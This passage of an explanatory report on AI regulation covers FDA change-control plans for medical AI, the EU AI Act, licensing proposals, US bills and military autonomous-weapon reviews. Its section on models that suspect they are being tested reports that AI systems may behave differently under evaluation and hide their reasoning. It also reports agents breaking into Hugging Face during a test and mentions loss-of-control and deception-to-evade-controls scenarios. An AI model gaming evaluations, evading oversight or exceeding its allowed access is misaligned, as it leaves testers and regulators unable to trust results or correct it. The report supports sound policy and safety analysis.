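| Intensive care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | Yes |
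| Intensive care monitor | The maker wants to claim that it now predicts a crisis before it begins | No, the claim is new |
| Skin lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | It uses images from a heat-sensing camera | No, the plan doesn't mention such cameras |
| Skin lesion software | Patients use it instead of clinicians | No, this brings risks the plan didn't address |
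| Ventilator software | The maker retrains it as planned but uses a different method to decide the right answers | No, the maker didn't follow the protocol |

A change can be on the list and still need a new application, as the ventilator example shows. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court order.

Section 515C also requires a competitor that names the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with one the maker updated under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application. Without this rule, changes that no reviewer had examined could pass from one predicate device to the next.

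### Retraining for a new scanner

Suppose the FDA authorises a stroke alert that catches 88% of blockages (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of patients without one (its specificity). The alert's plan lets the maker retrain the model on images from new CT scanners. Before each release, the maker must test the new version on 800 scans from the new scanner, half of them with a blockage. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85%, and the new version must do no worse than the old one on the scanners already covered. The test set is sequestered, meaning the people who build the model have no access to it.

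A hospital then buys a new scanner, and the existing software catches only 80% of blockages on its images. The maker retrains the model, which now catches 356 of the 400 blockages (89%) and correctly finds no blockage in 362 of the 400 patients without one (90.5%). It also does as well as before on the older scanners. Because the plan covers this change, the maker updates the label, tells its customers and releases the new version without waiting for the FDA.

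While testing, the engineers notice that the retrained model can also detect bleeding in the brain, and they want to add an alert for it. Although the results look excellent, the maker has to apply again because this change is outside the plan. The FDA has never considered what a missed bleed would do to a patient or what pass mark would be good enough.

The pass marks matter as much as the list of changes. Software whose stroke detection rate falls from 88% to 85% on a new scanner still passes, although it misses three more strokes in every hundred. The FDA therefore asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. If makers compared it only with the one before, small losses could add up over successive versions, as they can along a chain of predicates.

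### Using the same test again

A sequestered test set becomes less trustworthy each time the maker uses it. Suppose a retrained model really catches only 83% of blockages. On 400 cases, it would still score 85% or more about 16% of the time by luck. If the maker tries ten such models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The best of the ten would score about 86% on average, even though none of them is really better than 83%.

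Retrained versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so ten attempts would help the maker less than this. But the shared mistakes also mean that if the 400 cases happen to be unusually easy, every later version will score too high as well. And if the engineers learn which scans the model got wrong, they can adjust it to get those scans right without improving it for other patients.

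The safest remedy is a new test set for each update, but a large stroke centre that confirms 50 blockages a month would need eight months to collect 400. A maker could instead raise the pass mark. With ten bad models, the mark would have to rise from 85% to 88% to keep the chance of at least one passing at about 5%. A good model with a true detection rate of 89% would then fail about a quarter of the time. Alternatively, an outside organisation could hold the scans, limit the number of attempts and report only whether the model passed. The FDA leaves the choice to the maker, but asks any maker that plans to reuse test data how it will keep its developers from learning too much about the data.

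This issue arose in an update to Fibresolve, a program that uses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, used a PCCP to add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients whose scans had supported the original authorisation.

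The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and raised three fewer false alarms. The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, and the update easily met that condition. The study is good evidence that the new version isn't much worse, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence of improvement. The researchers list the reuse of the 300 patients as a limitation.

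### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile unless about two-thirds of the 43 plans came in 2024, but in both, most devices have no plan.

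Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be that makers have to choose their tests and pass marks before they know what they will want to change. Makers can also use a "special" 510(k) for many changes, which lets them decide later. Hospitals can't always learn what a plan allows. Among the devices with plans, 72% had public documents that covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

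### The EU's test

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider had already described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

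The exception resembles a PCCP but is much less developed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. European device law has no equivalent concept of substantial modification and handles changes mainly through the maker's quality system and notified body. A maker may therefore have to judge the same retraining by two different tests.

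The larger difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews every PCCP, and a notified body will probably do the same for most medical AI in Europe. But the provider of an AI safety component for a water supply will assess its own system, so nobody outside the company has to approve its list of planned changes. The company could describe these changes so broadly that almost any later update would fit. National authorities can still object afterwards, but the changed system may already be in use by then.

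### When the supplier changes the model

A PCCP is based on the assumption that the maker decides when its product changes, but this may not hold for a device built on another company's foundation model. Such a device often sends text to the supplier's computers and uses the reply, so the supplier can change how the device behaves without modifying the device itself. According to Hall Render, the underlying model may affect what a product refuses to answer, which content policies it follows and how it formats its output.

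Suppose an insulin assistant uses a supplier's language model to turn a patient's words into a blood sugar reading, from which fixed code calculates the dose. The supplier then updates the model. If the new model writes "110 mg/dL" where the old one wrote "110", the assistant may reject every reading, and the maker will soon find out. A less visible change could be more dangerous. When a patient said "about the same as yesterday", the old model might have asked for a number, while the new one fills in yesterday's. The maker has changed nothing and its code still works as designed, but the dose is now based on yesterday's reading.

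In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Arnold & Porter describes a range of possible controls on changes in general, from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A PCCP could cover some supplier updates, for instance by letting the maker adopt a new version of the model once that version passes the original tests. But the maker can run those tests before the switch only if it controls when the switch happens.

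With version pinning, the device keeps using one named version of the model, even after the supplier releases a newer one. This gives the maker control over changes to the model for a while, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. A supplier might also change the filters around a model without changing the version's name. A maker can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though it then has to find and fix the model's faults without the supplier's help.

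A notice clause in the contract requires the supplier to warn the maker before changing or retiring a version of the model. The notice has to be long enough for the maker to test the assistant with the new model and for the FDA to review the change. If testing takes 60 days and the review takes 85, as long as the FDA took to clear UpDoc, the maker needs 145 days. With 90 days' notice, it would have to withdraw the assistant for almost two months or use a model that the FDA hadn't reviewed.

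If the supplier gives no notice of a change, the maker has to rely on repeated benchmarking. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. By the rule of three, a test of 300 patient messages has a 95% chance of exposing a dangerous error that affects 1 message in 100. If the error affects 1 message in 10,000, the chance is only 3%, and rerunning the same messages every night hardly improves it, so nightly tests can't show that a change is safe. The maker also sends its test questions to the supplier every night, so it needs a promise that the supplier won't train on them.

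### Would suppliers open their files?

Makers and the FDA would both find this easier if they knew more about the underlying model. The FDA already lets a component's supplier file confidential information about it, which reviewers can consult when another company's device uses that component. In the 2026 paper, the agency suggested a voluntary version for AI, the Foundation Model Device Master File. According to Innolitics, it might include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its device was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

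If twenty devices use the same model, one good file could let the FDA read about it once instead of piecing together twenty incomplete accounts from device makers who know little about it. When the supplier updates the model, the agency could also see which devices might be affected.

It is unclear whether suppliers would take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices probably bring in little of a large AI company's revenue, and a detailed account of training data and known failures could help a rival or a plaintiff if it leaked. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use such disclosures to attract device makers. That might persuade a small supplier that wants medical customers, but it is less likely to persuade one whose model device makers already want to use.

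The FDA has more influence over device makers than over their model suppliers, because makers need its permission to sell. It could decline to authorise a higher-risk device unless the maker can keep a tested version running until it has checked the next one. Makers would then have to get their suppliers to pin model versions and give adequate notice of changes, or choose a model they can run themselves. The FDA would learn less about the model than it would from a full master file, but the requirement would protect patients from sudden changes without depending on a supplier's goodwill. Small makers would have the most trouble negotiating such terms, so the requirement could leave the market to larger companies.

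## Can general-purpose models be approved this way?

A device review starts from the maker's statement of what the product is for. Viz.ai said that ContaCT would alert specialists to blocked brain arteries. The FDA could use that statement to list the ways the software might hurt someone, decide which scans belonged in the test and choose a risk tier. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make such a statement. The same model might draft a lease, find a bug in a bank's software and tell a patient how much insulin to take, and the developer may never hear about any of it. A reviewer therefore wouldn't know which errors to count, which users to count them among, or how bad each error would be.

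Regulators can avoid this problem by reviewing each finished application, whatever model it runs on, or by assigning the model itself to a risk tier based on its dangerous capabilities.

### Applications and capabilities

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a reviewer can check whether they are safe and work. An insulin assistant, for example, has known users and a right answer for each dose, and the FDA already plans to test such products as a whole. The institute says it may be impossible to identify every possible harm from a base model in advance. It would still require developers to document their base models, including the training data, because reviewers of finished applications need that information.

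Application reviewers never see some dangers, however. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network doesn't declare an intended use. A company that lets a new model run as an agent on its own computers hasn't sold it, so there is no product to review.

Capability tiers group general-purpose models by whether they could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape their developer's control. Many leading developers have published such tiers since making safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The EU AI Act has a simpler version, with a single upper tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't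 need anyone's approval to release it. The amount of computation is easy to measure but is a crude guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

A regulator probably needs both kinds of review, because a capability tier wouldn't show whether the insulin advice is correct, and a review of the insulin assistant wouldn't show whether the underlying model can attack a hospital.

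### Tiers that change over a model's life

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most detailed proposal for tiering models. It sketches four tiers of expected harm, from acceptable to unacceptable, and attaches precautions to each in advance. In its example, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one. If no precaution can bring a model down to an acceptable tier, the developer shouldn't deploy it.

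The developer would assess the model repeatedly, starting before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At that point the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to shut down a hospital's computers, and 1% succeed without help from AI. Suppose all of them would use the new model, and it can be released only if it would add no more than one successful attack a year.

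| Time of assessment | What the developer knows | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | It forecasts that the model would raise the success rate to 3% | 4 |
| After training | Tests suggest 5% | 8 |
| At release | Safeguards stop 90% of the groups from using the model | 0.8 |
| Two months later | Someone publishes a way round the safeguards, which now stop only 50% | 4 |

The forecast gives the developer reason to prepare safeguards and protection against theft before the model exists. The model qualifies for release with its safeguards on, but two months later it no longer qualifies, even though nobody has changed it. A single approval at release would miss this.

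The example also shows why Caputo and colleagues don't want tiers to rest on capability tests alone. The 5% figure means little without estimates of how many groups will try and how many the safeguards will stop. Developers know their own models but lack information about the criminals, which government AI security institutes would supply under the proposal. Capability tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task today might do it tomorrow with better instructions.

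Cybersecurity suits this calculation of likelihood and damage fairly well, since there are records of past attacks and small incidents will probably come before large ones. Nobody has such a record for loss of control, so Caputo and colleagues would use a set of representative scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that fully comes true and lower tiers for partial signs of it. Where scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on capability. This is sensible, but it makes the tiers least reliable for the harms that worry people most. The proposal also leaves open who should decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision companies now make themselves.

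### The argument for an approval agency

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" want a public body to make that decision, with the power to refuse. Andrew Tutt, whose 2017 article made the general case, compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs, which people also used before anyone understood how they worked. The AI Now Institute has collected several later versions of the proposal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, and perhaps one to develop them, as governments already do for nuclear power and air travel. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and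 Stuart Russell wanted the depth of review to vary, since the FDA is also stricter with drugs than with food supplements.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it gives the best reason for requiring approval before release. A drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong motive to do what the agency asks. The agency has less power after release, and large technology companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

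Requiring approval also helps people learn how products work. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the study, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. Doctors and insurers use this information, and can refuse a drug that the FDA approved too easily. The AI Now Institute thinks approval could produce similar knowledge about AI, whose developers have little reason to publish what they know. If hospitals and insurers had this evidence, they could also refuse AI products that were approved too easily.

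Licensing proposals lost support for a while. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from licensing to laws that require developers to write and publish a safety framework. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing licences again.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

In 2024 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They list several reasons it fits the most advanced models badly: the product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, those harms can spread from person to person, and many companies share the work of building and running a model. They don't rule out approval, and they expect better testing methods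 and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the difficulties.

A drug trial has an endpoint, the result that decides whether the drug worked, such as survival after five years. It is unclear what the endpoint would be for a model that both drafts leases and finds bugs. AI Now Institute argues that developers should therefore have to say what problem a system solves and show that it does. That works for an application. For the model itself, a regulator could choose a few endpoints for harm, such as how much the model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and not try to measure overall benefit. But the regulator then couldn't weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does with every drug. Caputo and colleagues want the decision to include benefits too, but admit that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare.

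General-purpose models also have no real equivalent of a clinical trial. Researchers can run a controlled experiment in which one group of novices uses the model and another uses only an internet search, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. The result can be used directly in an estimate of expected harm, but it covers only one task, which someone had to think of in advance. A drug company can also expand its trials from 20 volunteers to 300 and then 3,000, and an unforeseen side effect will mostly hurt people who agreed to take part. If a model helps someone release a virus, the victims will not have agreed to the risk. Developers can copy part of the drug sequence by releasing a model to a few customers first, which should expose common accidents. This is less likely to expose misuse, because carefully chosen customers are unlikely to attempt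 it.

### When a model suspects a test

Stroke-alert software processes a test scan exactly as it processes a real one, but recent general-purpose models often suspect that they are being tested and may then act differently. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

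Suppose a tester puts a model through 3,000 trials and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the model classifies 96% of the trials as likely tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it treats a situation as real, so the bound for those situations is 3/120, or 1 in 40. A model that failed in 1 of every 100 such situations would still have about a 30% chance of showing no failures in those 120 trials. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound slowly, because only 1 in 25 would provide this evidence.

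This is the worst case. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, and if it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, the test results carry over better. But the true share could be higher than 96%. The institute found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without leaving a trace.

Regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, testers can build trials of AI models from records of real use, and developers can keep measuring the models' behaviour after release. But deception can arise in a language model without a programmer writing it, so regulators can't rely on finding a guilty engineer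 or suspicious code.

### Capacity, capture and delay

A licensing agency needs people who can judge the tests, and governments have few. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed requirement for testing before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Because there are only about five frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models, the paper suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The FDA, by comparison, handles hundreds of AI devices a year. The shortage of capacity looks solvable if Congress pays for the staff and tools, at least while the number of labs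 stays small.

Companies regulated by the FDA pay fees that fund its reviews and keep it staffed. But the AI Now Institute points out that the agency must also regularly account to those companies for its budget, and that officials often move between the agency and the industry. These ties can lead to what economists call capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Large firms may even welcome a licensing requirement, because small rivals can't afford the paperwork.

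In 2026, the White House showed large companies a set of rules for reviewing advanced models but didn't publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely left out of the preview. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A regulator that relied on companies' drafts would be on its way to being captured by them, though a company lobbying for its own draft doesn't prove that this has happened. Published rules, public funding and testers whom the developer doesn't choose would each reduce the risk.

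Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" in an article that the AI Now Institute quotes. Delaying releases does have drawbacks, including for safety. If a developer improves its model every 90 days and each review takes 60, users spend two-thirds of their time on a version with faults that the developer has already fixed. Tiers would limit this harm, because only the most capable models would wait for review. A regulator could also authorise some updates in advance, as the FDA does for devices. Some harm from delay would remain, and whether to accept it depends on how likely a catastrophic release is, which nobody can estimate well.

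### Harm before release

A drug company must apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, and again before it sells the drug. Until the first trial, the company can keep the drug locked away where it can't hurt anyone. But an AI model can do harm before its release if a thief copies it, or if the company uses it internally and it does something nobody intended.

A general-purpose model can do harm even during a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, cites developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" as one reason for new legislation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wants the law to put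 independent monitors inside every company that builds such systems.

A rule that applies only at release would come too late for any of this. Supporters of approval can respond by moving the review earlier. The Oxford group proposes an assessment before training, and Anderljung and colleagues propose a licence to develop. The regulator would then supervise research, which is more intrusive than anything the FDA does with medical software, but this seems hard to avoid for the few models in the top tier.

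### Voluntary testing in the United States

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to have a general-purpose model tested before release. An executive order in June invited companies to give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

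The unpublished rules that Stan criticised followed in August, and they too are officially voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they are voluntary "in name only". A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well feel unable to refuse. If so, the United States has something like licensing without the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

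On 29 September, President Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed on 3 December that each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Each company also hires its own auditor. Europe's notified bodies have the same weakness, since their customers choose and pay them, but they can at least refuse a certificate that the maker needs.

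### The proposals before Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress would replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a fourth text, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December as a model for legislators. The institute's summary lists the dangers as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control.

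| Proposal | When testing is due | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Under rules for the most advanced models | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |
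| AI Threat Prevention Act (model text) | Before use or deployment | Independent testers | Outright ban on the most dangerous systems |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it sorted developers as well as models and gave larger companies more duties. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. It is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A tester could confirm that a developer follows its own safety framework, but no federal rule would limit how much risk that framework may allow.

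Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to the FDA's approach. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a manufacturer does before selling a high-risk medical device. But because the requirement applies at release, it would do little about a model that causes harm inside the company before then.

The SAFE AI Act draft, from two Democrats and a Republican, covers that gap by requiring tests before internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft relies most heavily on government expertise, so the worry about CAISI's staffing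 applies most to it. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

The proposals differ most in what happens after release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on reports of "critical safety incidents". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. A deception counts only if it happens outside a designed test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill would go further than the rules for medical devices by requiring developers to report a theft before anyone was hurt. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended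 actions that their models take against other people. The MONITOR Act and the Future of Life Institute's text focus mainly on the decision before release.

Senators also disagree about who should do the testing. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let them challenge a blocked release in court. Unlike the other bills, it would override state AI laws.

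Blocking a release matters more when people will be able to download the model's weights. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a regulator finds a serious fault, the company can switch the model off the same day, as it could a faulty stroke alert. Once people have downloaded the weights, no recall can reach every copy. A regulator with too few reviewers could therefore examine downloadable models in the top tier more strictly before release, and accept more uncertainty about those that developers can still withdraw.

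## How are military AI systems tested and approved?

Military AI has no outside regulator comparable to the FDA, which reviews medical software such as stroke alerts but neither pays for it nor uses it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, sets the requirements for a weapon, pays for it, tests it, approves it and uses it in combat. Testers and lawyers may be independent of the office buying the weapon, but they answer to the same secretary. The EU AI Act doesn't provide an outside regulator either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopts an army's drone-tracking software, the Act does apply to that use.

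Military testers also face an opponent who adapts. In 1,000 test flights, for example, an automatic gun that protects a base from small drones might stop 98% of the 900 drones that fly in normally and 40% of the 100 that come in low behind trees, or about 92% overall. An average like this would be a fair forecast for a medical product if future patients resembled those in the test. But an enemy who discovers the gun's weakness will send every drone in low, and 60 in 100 will get through instead of 8. The average is therefore a poor guide to the gun's value in war. Testers need the result for the worst attack they can find, so someone has to play the enemy and look for it.

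Combat data are scarce, and data from the last war may not describe the next opponent. Test results are mostly secret because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. In *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A December 2024 law requires the Defense Department to report its approvals of autonomous weapons to Congress each year through 2029, but the public gets no equivalent of the summaries the FDA publishes for medical devices.

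### From the test range to the field

Engineers begin with developmental testing, which compares a system with its specification while they can still change the design. For the counter-drone gun, they might measure how far away its camera can recognise a drone and how quickly the gun stops after someone presses the stop button. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions against people acting as the enemy. A gun that meets its specification can still fail this stage, perhaps because the crew can't tell from the screen which object the gun is about to shoot.

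For the largest programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plan and reports the results to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 to get a judgement independent of the service buying the weapon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46 people.

Safety engineers rank each hazard under the military standard MIL-STD-882E. A hazard that could kill someone is high risk if its probability over the life of one weapon is at least 1 in 1,000, serious if it is between that and 1 in a million, and medium if it is lower. The greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. For software, engineers use the amount of control the software has instead of probability, much as in the FDA's proposed grid. Software that could kill someone without any human action gets the most thorough checks.

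Military lawyers then decide whether the weapon is lawful. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it accurately enough to distinguish military targets from civilians. With an AI weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (putting a system into operational use), under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

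Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the weapon's design, its test plans and a preliminary legal review. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.

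In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must cover realistic conditions and possible enemy action. Operators must have suitable training, lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The developer must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

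Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgement or specify who decides. A single level would be hard to write for both a missile interceptor and a weapon that targets people, but without one the three officials have no fixed standard to apply. The directive also sets no fixed limit on risk. It requires the level of unintended attacks to be acceptable for the mission, but not as low as it would be if the weapon never fired. It leaves the research under secretary to set the minimum thresholds.

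### Three versions of a counter-drone gun

Like a medical device's tier, a weapon's path through the directive depends on its intended use.

| Version of the gun | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The crew selects each drone, and the gun aims and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The gun selects and shoots drones attacking a staffed base, and the crew can stop it | Autonomous, with operator supervision | No |
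| The gun moves on a vehicle and hunts the people launching the drones | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The second version is exempt because it defends an installation with people in it, fires only at equipment, and has an operator who can intervene. The exemption covers defence against attacks that arrive too fast or in numbers too large for a person to select each target. Similar exemptions cover systems that defend crewed ships and vehicles or deployed unmanned ones, and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only on equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

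The exemption from senior review makes sense because it lets people defend themselves in time, but it doesn't make the exempt weapons low-risk. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The batteries were defending troops and bases from missiles, and their crews could intervene, so a similar use today would probably be exempt.

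A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved earlier. This resembles the EU's test for a substantial modification, except that medical regulators have no reason to consider enemy countermeasures.

In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials involved. The waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. However, the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require the senior review to follow later. A weapon could therefore stay in use after the emergency without the three officials ever having examined it.

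### From the 2024 framework to NSPM-11

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for many other things. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for these uses, alongside a presidential memorandum called NSM-25. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It classed others as high-impact, including identifying people from biometric data alone for military action. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, and it had to monitor the system once it was in use. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

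President Trump replaced this arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework.

| | October 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | A list of uses, including civilian casualty estimates before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
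| Extra duties | For a list of high-impact uses | No list, but a governance policy due within 90 days |
| Testing | By each agency, before high-impact use | Common methods due within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Revised Directive 3000.09 due within 90 days, then annual reviews |

*Speed Over Caution*, in Small Wars Journal (2026), describes the change as a shift from governance first to adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. NSPM-11 does require AI to be reliable and controllable, and common test methods would help programmes that now each invent their own. The problem is that the old limits ended at once, before their replacements had been written.

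Some of those limits may return, because NSPM-11 calls for the new governance policy to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules have their own high-impact category, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards. But the military may decide that much of this isn't appropriate. The common test methods might also stay secret, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

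The revision of Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the process. The official in charge told reporters that the 2023 version made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" to the 2012 original, according to Breaking Defense, though it also added a working group and a flowchart to help programmes through the review.

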